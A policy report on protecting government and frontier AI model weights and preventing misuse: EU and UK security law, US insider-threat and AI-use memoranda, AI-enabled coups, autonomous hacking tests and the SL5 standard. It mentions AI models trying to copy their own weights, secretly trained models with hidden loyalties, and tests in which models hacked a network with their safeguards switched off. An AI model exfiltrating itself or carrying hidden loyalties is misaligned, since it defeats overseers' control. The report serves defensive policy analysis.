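IViR's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the boundary between national and public security is difficult to draw. An agency that investigates terrorism may use the same software for both. The analysis also finds that the Act's national security exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law, so a future ruling could narrow it.

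The Act also excludes systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. Separately, it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions.

If a public institute trains a language model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to study how such models learn grammar, the EU AI Act does not require it to protect the weights while it uses the model only for science. The weights would be just as useful to a thief during that period as after it.

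The labour ministry then licenses the model from the institute for a chatbot that explains unemployment benefits. The model no longer serves only science, so the research exclusion ends. The institute is probably the provider of the model, and the ministry is the provider of the chatbot. If the chatbot also decided who receives the benefit, it would be a high-risk system. From December 2027, the ministry would have to make such a system resistant to attacks that change its outputs. That rule mainly covers tampering, and the duty to protect the weights from theft would come from the rules on general-purpose models.

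Next, an intelligence service takes a copy of the model to sort intercepted messages. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, the Act doesn't cover this use, even though it covers the civilian one. The law is less clear about the copied weights. The national security exclusion mentions only AI systems, while the research exclusion mentions both systems and models, so a literal reading might still require the institute to protect the model on the intelligence service's servers. But the Act also preserves each country's powers over national security, so the Commission could hardly inspect those servers. The sensible reading is that the service protects its own copy under national secrecy rules and the institute remains responsible for the civilian copies.

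If the service later lent its system to the police for a fraud investigation, the Act would cover that use, and the police would have to ensure the system complied. A legal researcher writes in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that even brief civilian use is enough to bring a system under the Act.

### The security duty on the most capable models

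The Act's strongest security rule covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

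The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* explains that this protection should take account of theft, accidental leaks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It suggests securing algorithms and datasets as well as weights, so the duty may extend to some algorithmic insights.

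Few public projects in Europe are likely to have reached the threshold. ALIA-40B, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center released in 2025, took roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, judging by its size and training data, or about a fifth of the threshold. The centre published the model's weights in any case.

"Adequate" is a vague standard, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the duty in some other way.

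The security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders with roughly the capability of ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also include insiders, both dishonest staff and AI models trying to copy their own weights. This standard is close to RAND's SL3. The code does not explicitly list hostile states, but signatories must add any other attackers they expect. A frontier developer could hardly claim to expect no foreign spies, but it can still decide how capable a spy to plan for.

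Samwald and colleagues then list specific measures for unreleased weights. The main ones are:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy;
- encryption in storage and transit, and alerts if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device;
- limits on how fast data can leave through software that has access to the weights;
- background checks on people who might be able to read or change them;
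- checks for tampering in the training data.

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same aim, but the measures are still more specific than any public US rule for agencies. NSPM-12, for instance, does not require agencies to keep track of copies.

The security commitment ends once a developer publishes a model's weights, and it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The second exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download a better model instead, but a public body may still need to protect such a model from tampering or prevent it from leaking secret training data.

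Signatories to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. Unlike the rules in California and New York, this applies even if nobody is hurt. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death and property damage but not theft, so a provider that had not signed the code could argue that it had nothing to report.

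### Enforcement and dates

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article makes no exception for public bodies. A ministry has no turnover in the usual sense, so its limit would probably be €15 million. For AI systems, each member state decides to what extent its own authorities can be fined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. A government could therefore exempt its ministries from fines that it imposes on companies for the same violation.

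The Commission can also demand information, test a model and ask a provider to withdraw it. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice". A shortage of staff may be one reason. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

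An amending regulation delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the security duty on general-purpose models. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* lists the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
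| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models, including security |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems built into products |

### Security law for EU institutions and national governments

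Smaller models and the computers around them come under general cybersecurity law. EU institutions have their own rules in Regulation 2023/2841, which has been binding since January 2024. Each institution, from the Commission to the smallest agency, must manage its cyber risks, assess its cybersecurity maturity every two years and keep a security plan. After a significant incident, it must send CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

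The regulation covers the systems that store model weights, though it does not mention the weights. It largely excludes systems that handle EU classified information, which have separate secrecy rules. A board of representatives from the institutions oversees compliance. It can warn an institution, recommend an audit or advise others to stop sending that institution data, but it can't impose a fine.

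The NIS2 Directive applies to national governments through each country's own legislation. Countries had until October 2024 to pass that legislation, and in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 that were late. The directive covers central government bodies of any size, and regional ones whose failure could cause serious disruption. These bodies must manage risks in areas such as access control, encryption and suppliers, and they have the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines as the EU institutions.

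The NIS2 directive imposes security obligations on ministries but not on some AI companies. It covers ministries because they are part of central government, but it covers a company only if it works in a listed sector, such as cloud computing or data centres. A start-up that trains models on rented computers might therefore not be covered, even if its cloud provider is. Companies that are covered may face larger fines than ministries, because each country can choose not to fine public bodies at all. For large companies in the most critical sectors, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover.

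NIS2 also has a wider security exclusion than the AI Act, covering public bodies that work in law enforcement and public security as well as defence and national security. A police force that builds its own AI system may therefore have duties under the AI Act but none under NIS2.

NIS2 covers organisations that mainly do applied research for commercial use, but it covers universities only if a member state chooses to include them. Two publicly funded laboratories could therefore train similar models and have quite different security duties.

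### AI factories and gigafactories

Europe's main joint ventures in AI computing are the AI factories, which give start-ups, researchers and public bodies access to supercomputers and technical help. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, national governments and industry associations, had selected 19 of them by October 2025. The planned gigafactories would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and private investors would provide most of the funding. The final selection of gigafactories is unconfirmed as of early December 2026.

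Responsibility at an AI factory is divided much as it is at Los Alamos. A hosting organisation, often a national computing centre, runs the machine under an agreement with EuroHPC and controls the building and hardware. A start-up that trains a model there normally keeps the weights. If the model passes the systemic risk threshold and reaches the market, the AI Act makes the start-up responsible for the model's security, even though it depends on the host for physical protection.

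JUPITER, the German supercomputer linked to one of the factories, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same type used in Venado. At 40% of its top speed, the full machine could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about two weeks.

EuroHPC's founding regulation makes site security one of the criteria for choosing a host and allows limits on suppliers for security reasons. The EU amended it in January 2026 to provide for gigafactories, with safeguards on how companies from outside the EU can be involved. These rules affect who builds and runs the machines, but we know of no published standard for protecting weights at either type of site. A tenant should therefore ask for the code's measures in its contract with the host. Gigafactories are the better place to require these measures because, as with the Portsmouth campus, most have not been built yet.

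### The British government's own standards

UK government departments and their agencies must follow a security standard, GovS 007, and have the defences of their most important systems assessed under a scheme called GovAssure. Both requirements are binding as government policy but not as law. They cover computers and data in general, including any model weights.

Under GovAssure, which began in 2023, a department identifies its critical systems and assigns each a baseline or enhanced profile, depending on the threat. It then rates itself against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. Independent reviewers check the ratings, and the department agrees a plan to fix the weaknesses. A department that trained a frontier model could give it the enhanced profile, but it might never identify an experimental model as a critical system, even if the model's weights were valuable.

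In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that the scheme's reviewers had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical systems. A year later the government published a £210 million Cyber Action Plan and conceded that it would miss its target of making every public body resilient to known weaknesses by 2030. Independent checks exposed the gaps, and British law does not require such checks for private AI developers.

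The government also published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from design to the safe disposal of models. Under the code, developers should track their AI assets and give confidential weights proportionate protection. The code is voluntary and applies equally to companies and public bodies. It is not meant for academics who build AI only for research and never deploy it. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned it into a technical standard that departments could write into their contracts.

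### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update 2018 regulations on essential services. The bill would extend those regulations to large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. These organisations would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. The maximum penalty would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Whether the bill had become law by early December 2026 is unconfirmed, and many of its duties need further regulations before they take effect.

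The bill does not cover government departments as such. Some public bodies, such as National Health Service trusts in England, already come under the 2018 regulations because they provide an essential service. Ministers have said that the Cyber Action Plan will hold departments to equivalent standards. However, no regulator could fine a department for breaking those standards, although one might be able to fine the company that ran its data centre.

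There is a reasonable case for not fining departments, since a fine only moves public money around and a minister can order improvements directly. But those orders depend on the minister's priorities, which can change with the next budget. Outsiders also can't see whether a department obeyed, because the government does not normally publish GovAssure's results for individual systems. Publishing a summary for each department would put some pressure on departments without giving attackers a list of weaknesses.

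### Public computers and company partnerships in the UK

The UK's largest public AI computer is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 of the same Nvidia chips. At 40% of its top speed, it could train a model past the EU's systemic risk threshold in about two months. No British law would require anyone to protect that model's weights to a particular standard. Their security would depend on the university, the funder's terms and the user's precautions. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, expects the organisations it supports to manage security risks in work with foreign partners, but there is no known published standard for protecting weights on Isambard-AI.

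The UK government's partnerships with AI companies are looser still. It signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, covering public services, computing infrastructure and research on security risks. Neither is legally binding or sets a standard for protecting models that the two sides share, so any binding duties have to come from later contracts. Many government contracts require Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic protections such as prompt software updates. These protections would do little to stop the professional hackers that the EU's code is meant to guard against. The Ministry of Defence has stricter requirements for its suppliers.

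### Where public bodies are held to more or less

European law imposes the same most important security duty on ministries and companies. British policy requires more of a government department than of a private developer, but only the government can enforce the extra requirements.

| Rule | Force in early December 2026 | What it protects | Public bodies compared with companies |
|---|---|---|---|
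| AI Act security duty | Binding for models with systemic risk | The model and its infrastructure | The same, with the same exclusions |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The model, especially unreleased weights | The same |
| Regulation 2023/2841 | Binding on EU institutions | Computers and data | More than companies outside NIS2, but no fines |
| NIS2 | Binding through national laws | Computers and data | Wider coverage of central government, but fines are optional and security bodies are exempt |
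| GovS 007 and GovAssure | Binding as UK government policy | Computers and data | More |
| UK AI security code | Voluntary | The model and its data | The same |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Passage unconfirmed | Computers and services | Less, because departments are outside it |

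## What stops misuse of government AI by insiders, users and officials?

Agencies have fairly good defences against an employee who abuses access to an AI system, and weaker ones against a user who uses it for a forbidden purpose. Security measures do almost nothing to stop officials who direct its use for unlawful purposes. That job falls to inspectors general, Congress, courts and whistleblowers, and secrecy makes it harder for all of them. In June 2026 President Trump cancelled the most specific limits on how national security agencies may use AI, and no published replacement is known.

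### Three kinds of misuse

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a model that searches and summarises intercepted messages. An engineer who maintains the servers copies the weights and sells them to a foreign government. An analyst authorised to query the model asks it about his former wife's new partner. The agency's director orders staff to use the model to find out which journalists are talking to members of Congress.

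A system that limits and records access can stop or catch the engineer, because he breaks the access rules. The analyst already has all the access he needs, and a computer cannot easily detect that he is using it for the wrong purpose.

The director's order would not set off any alarm designed to prevent theft, because the weights stay on the server, every user has a clearance, and the encryption and guards work as intended. The people who would normally investigate suspicious use also report to the director.

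### Insider threat programmes

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after the Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. The order, which appears in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), requires the head of every agency that operates or uses a classified network to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and to put a senior official in charge of protecting classified information. It also covers contractors who use those networks.

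The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy* set minimum standards in 2012. Agencies must be able to monitor what users do on all classified networks, and must combine this activity data with other records, such as foreign travel, financial disclosures and polygraph results. A large download may mean little by itself, but it is more suspicious if the employee also has unexplained income. Cleared staff must sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them, and must take training within 30 days of starting and every year after.

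These programmes suit the engineer's case well because monitoring software could raise an alert when someone reads the whole weights file or plugs in an unapproved drive. But the standards cover classified information and networks, so a civilian agency that keeps a valuable model on an unclassified system does not have to monitor its staff this way.

The programmes also depend on colleagues reporting suspicious behaviour. Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Air National Guard, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his supervisors had known he was looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report it properly. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

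The 2011 order makes the defense secretary and the NSA director jointly responsible for technical standards, partly under National Security Directive 42. That part of the order needs updating because NSPM-12 rescinded the directive in June 2026 (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The duty to run insider threat programmes does not depend on the directive.

### Access limits, logs and known abuses

Least-privilege access is the main technical defence against both the engineer and the analyst. An agency can divide among different people the power to query the model, read its weights, change it and manage its logs. Logs are poor evidence if the engineer who runs the servers can delete them. The agency can also require two people to approve any copy of the weights.

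One federal policy partly undermines efforts to prevent insider misuse. OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets its main rules on how civilian agencies use AI. It tells agencies to share the models they build or commission, including the weights, across the government. Agencies may refuse if sharing would break a law or contract, or create an identifiable security risk. Sharing saves money, but every agency that receives a model adds administrators who could copy it.

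An analyst who misuses his access is harder to catch. An agency can make users type a reason before each search, and auditors can check a sample of the reasons against real cases. But with a language model, the analyst may never have to type the name of the person he is looking for. He could ask for everyone who called a particular clinic twice last week and find that person in the answer. The agency therefore needs to log the question, the records the model retrieved and the answer it gave.

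Most published figures on this kind of abuse concern ordinary databases rather than AI systems. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported to Congress 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance powers since 2003. One employee looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. Several cases were discovered only because the employee confessed, so the true number was probably higher. The Associated Press counted more than 325 police officers who resigned or were fired or suspended over database misuse between 2013 and 2015.

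Officials have also misused AI tools. In Sedgwick, Kansas, the police chief used cameras that automatically read number plates to track his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times in about four months.

The largest known figure for misuse comes from a court opinion released in 2023, which revealed that the FBI had wrongly searched a foreign intelligence database more than 278,000 times. That figure includes mistakes as well as abuse. In one search, an analyst looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight had strong enough links to suspected foreign influence to justify it. By the time the opinion was released, the FBI had changed its software so that searches excluded this database unless staff chose to include it. Searches about Americans fell from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022. A single hacking investigation accounted for about 1.9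 million of the 2021 searches, so the new default explains only part of the fall, but it probably did more than another training course would have.

### When the order comes from the top

The White House insider threat policy does not cover the president or vice president, because its definition of "employee" excludes them. It covers agency heads, but they also run the insider threat programmes. Keeping a model on an isolated network helps protect it from theft but can also make misuse by these officials easier to hide, because fewer outsiders can see it. The supplier may not be able to see how the agency uses the model, and NSPM-11 bars suppliers from keeping the power to switch it off.

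Inspectors general can demand documents, question staff and report to Congress. But the defense secretary can stop his department's inspector general from investigating matters such as intelligence or operational plans if he decides that national security requires it. Congress must be told within 30 days. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued.

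Congress can cut off a programme's money, and the law requires the government to keep the intelligence committees informed. But members can only question what they know about. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may initially tell just eight congressional leaders, who cannot discuss it with most of their colleagues or staff.

Unlike an inspector general, a court can order an agency to stop misusing AI. But someone has to sue, and people rarely know that a secret model has singled them out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. The government can also claim that evidence is a state secret, which sometimes ends a case.

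Staff are often the first to learn of an unlawful order. Under Executive Order 13587, insider threat programmes must not try to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing, but the logs used to catch spies also show who has been gathering evidence for a complaint. Intelligence staff have no whistleblower protection if they take classified information to the press. To be protected, they have to use official channels, which run through the executive branch.

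Those channels can fail when the complaint is about someone senior. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. If the inspector general finds it credible, the agency head has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine after the Justice Department advised that it did not qualify as an urgent concern. Congress got the complaint about three weeks late, and only after the inspector general had revealed that it existed.

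AI could weaken this check further by reducing the number of potential whistleblowers. A director who once needed fifty analysts to trace journalists' contacts might now need one.

### Rules for high-impact uses

Outside national security, M-25-21 sets binding rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, monitoring social media for law enforcement, and limiting the reach of protected speech. Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it and assess its impact, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, and offer affected people an appeal to a human. The agency must stop using any system that does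 not comply.

These practices prevent errors better than they prevent abuse, because a well-tested system can still serve an unlawful purpose. The paperwork does help investigators, because it records what the system is for and who signed off on the risk. Most agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses every year.

The largest gaps are in the most secret government work. M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices required for high-impact AI even on their other systems, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses. The definition of "agency" also excludes contractor-run government laboratories, although the Energy Department lists some of their uses anyway.

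Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs reported on all nine compliance questions for its 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others. The departments of Homeland Security and Justice were among those that had neither published an update nor replied. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their faces against a database.

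The Energy Department decided that two tools at Oak Ridge were not high-impact after all, which exempted them. Both were Microsoft Copilot products, so the decision may well be right. But agencies make these decisions themselves, and their chief AI officers can also waive individual practices that would seriously impede critical work. The department used a waiver to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos.

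### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, led to separate, binding limits on AI use in national security systems, set out in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). In June 2026, the White House cancelled both through a new memorandum, NSPM-11. Section 2(d) of NSPM-11 keeps some broad prohibitions and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for following them.

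| | Framework under NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine, including tracking people solely because they exercise their rights, and removing human control from nuclear launch decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Risky but permitted uses | Testing, a risk assessment and human oversight | Left to a policy due on 3 September 2026 |
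| Waivers | Up to a year at a time, for the risk practices only; reported to the national security adviser within three days | None set out for section 2(d) |
| Reports of misuse | Agencies must have processes for reporting and investigating misuse; staff need a way to raise concerns | No specific procedure |
| Public information | A yearly count of waivers | None required |
| Right to sue | None | None |

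The details on waivers and misuse reports come from the copy of the framework in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The framework was less strict than its list of bans suggests. It prohibited using AI with the "intent or purpose" of doing the listed things, and several bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The ban on tracking applied only if the agency acted "based solely on" someone's exercise of their rights, so the director in the example could have claimed he was also looking for leaks. Still, agencies had to set up processes for reporting and investigating misuse, and appoint officials to oversee their use of AI. NSPM-11 also bans unlawful surveillance, but does not assign anyone to look for it.

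The main complaint in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, is that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to rights without telling agencies how to protect them. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects non-citizens in the United States. The memorandum cannot take those rights away, and it requires agencies to follow the law, but staff may still build safeguards only for citizens.

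The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. It presents accountability as a chain of command that runs from voters through the elected president to the soldier. This view has some merit, because a commander who must answer for the result cannot use a completed checklist as an excuse.

Observers disagree about whether NSPM-11 makes AI policy more or less cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats the memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance as a restraint that Trump's earlier AI directives lacked. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive move from caution to speed. Both can be right, because NSPM-11 is stricter than the administration's earlier orders but looser than NSM-25.

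The chain of command can hold the analyst to account, and perhaps the director, but it does not help if the unlawful order comes from the top. Horowitz argues that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Nguyen notes that the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the government's own lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what surveillance is unlawful. In their joint assessment, both want Congress involved, and Nguyen wants it to write the surveillance ban into law. A statute would also outlast the president who signed it, which neither NSM-25 nor NSPM-11 is guaranteed to do.

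### Could a small group use government AI to seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the most extreme form of official misuse in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to seize or hold a country, and these people can refuse orders, stall or warn others. If AI could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

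"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them, and it could spread through the government and the armed forces before anyone noticed. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. A company executive could also try any of these, but would lack the command of an army that a head of state already has.

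Their proposed safeguards include:

- rules that government AI must not serve partisan interests, and that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup;
- models that refuse to help with a coup, and independent audits for hidden loyalties;
- strong security, so that nobody can secretly alter a model;
- several suppliers for military AI;
- access to capable models for more than one group, and more technical expertise in the legislature.

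They also advise against putting all frontier development into one central project unless other risks make it necessary.

Existing policies written for other purposes address some of this misuse. NSPM-11 instructs agencies to use several suppliers so that no company becomes indispensable, and section 1512 of the defence act covers tampering, which is how someone would plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. But no known federal rule limits how much military AI one person may direct.

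Critics can fairly call the most dramatic version of this scenario speculative, because AI would have to replace people who carry weapons and keep power stations running, and the remaining humans would probably notice. But a plotter does not need to replace everyone, and surveillance already takes fewer people than it used to. Rules are also easier to agree on before anyone stands to lose power from them.

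A model designed to refuse unlawful orders might also refuse lawful ones, since even judges can find it hard to tell the two apart. A mistaken refusal in battle could get people killed. The Pentagon made a similar point in its dispute with Anthropic. The model could refuse only flagrantly unlawful orders, such as an order to arrest the legislature. Even then, whoever controls the weights can retrain the model to obey, so the agency would need to require several people from different offices to approve any retraining.

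Sharing access also makes a model harder to protect from theft, because more people can reach it. Part of this risk is avoidable because overseers do not need a copy of the weights. Experts who work for Congress could test the model and read its logs on the government's own servers.

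## What would it take to keep a model from a hostile state, and who can supply it?

Nobody has yet shown that they can keep a frontier model from a leading state that badly wants it. The most detailed plan for doing so, a draft standard from 2026, calls for shielded buildings, a network with no outside connections and a physical limit on how fast data can leave. A company can buy most of that, but not government background checks, secret intelligence about who is planning an attack, or the power to arrest a spy.

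### The falling price of a skilled attack

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. The network's designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model had first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April.

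Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168, less than a human professional would charge for a day's work.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But a state that has stolen a model's weights can remove the safeguards too, so one theft could make the next one easier. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

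If a criminal can now rent skills that used to require a professional team, a project at SL2 may face attacks that RAND expected only from SL3 attackers. The whole test took place in software, so the result is not evidence about bribed employees or guarded buildings. It is still a good reason to keep weights on a network that outsiders cannot reach.

### The SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts from such a network. The SL5 Task Force, part of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, released this preliminary draft of a voluntary standard in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at AI companies, data centre firms and government. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that AI will probably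 be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

The standard is designed to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. By comparison, the EU's code of practice requires developers to plan for an attack by roughly ten professionals with €1 million.

The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. It reprints NIST's text for about 40 controls and adds guidance for AI to each. For many of them, it also specifies details that NIST leaves to the user. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation lets an organisation decide which actions need two people's approval. The standard specifies mainly operations on the most sensitive models and the encryption keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian.

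An agency already works from the same catalogue as the overlay, so it could adopt the overlay fairly easily. But this version covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force plans to build the full standard on the defence department's cloud level 6, which is for secret information.

The rules for buildings come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Every computer that can reach the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", which is enclosed by continuous walls, floor and ceiling and has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, from which a nearby spy could recover secrets, and special power equipment prevents similar leaks through the electricity supply. Wireless devices, cameras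 and microphones are forbidden. People enter through vestibules with interlocking doors, which stop anyone from following a colleague in, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

The government accredits real intelligence rooms, whereas the standard lets a company's own chief security officer accredit a Red Zone. The task force is unsure whether this gives meaningful assurance, and defence suppliers' self-assessments are not an encouraging precedent.

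### The zone that holds the weights

The isolated network contains a smaller, stricter one called the Weight Enclave. All work that needs the weights themselves happens there, including training the model, running it and studying its internal workings. The enclave runs only software that engineers have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may develop code inside it. Researchers work in the wider isolated network, where they can send the model questions and run experiments without accessing the weights. An intruder who took over a researcher's computer would still have to break into the enclave to reach the weights.

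Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. This makes it much harder for a developer to train one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange enormous updates. Under the standard, staff would have to carry those updates between sites on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. The task force concedes that such training may be infeasible.

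Securing the chips is harder than securing the building. Weights have to be unencrypted while a chip computes with them, so the standard calls for AI chips that decrypt weights only internally and block access even from the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design their hardware to resist physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add such features, so buyers have to request them long before ordering.

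### How long would it take to copy a terabyte?

The last defence is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave. It works even if nobody notices the theft, because a model's weights are huge while most of its legitimate output is text. The standard leaves the actual limit to each organisation. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the limit:

time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ limit in bits per second

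A terabyte is 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. At 1 megabit (10<sup>6</sup> bits) per second, copying it takes 8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 93 days. The table assumes that the thief has the whole outgoing connection day and night, that nobody notices, and that the file is not compressed. The last column shows how many people could receive answers at once over the same connection, assuming 50 tokens (word fragments) per second for each person and 32 bits per token.

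| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | People the connection could serve at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 6.25 million |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 625 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 62 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 6 |

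To hold off a thief for two years, by which time the model may well be outdated, the limit would have to be about 127 kilobits per second. That is enough for about 80 simultaneous users, which could be workable for a research team or a group of intelligence analysts but not for a public chatbot. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief could copy the file over that connection in under an hour and a half. The standard's main use case is a laboratory whose best model does AI research internally. Such a model is much easier to protect this way than one sold to the public.

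Other assumptions would change the times in the table greatly. Engineers can often compress weights to a quarter of their size with some loss of quality, which would cut every time by three-quarters. A thief inside several enclaves that held the same model could also take a different part from each. But a thief who hid in ordinary traffic and used only 1% of the connection would need 100 times as long. A cautious organisation should plan for the compressed file and the full connection, which would make its two-year limit about 32 kilobits per second, enough for 20 people.

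The bandwidth limit does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, and it only slows distillation, because the thief is after the model's answers rather than its weights. It also does not protect ideas, since a one-page description of a training method is about 3,000 bytes and could be sent in less than three seconds even at 10 kilobits per second.

### Protecting algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are therefore a separate security problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain them, many of which involve no hacking. The experts they consulted thought that spying through people was highly feasible for attackers at every level. Employees may also reveal insights by accident, for example in a conference talk.

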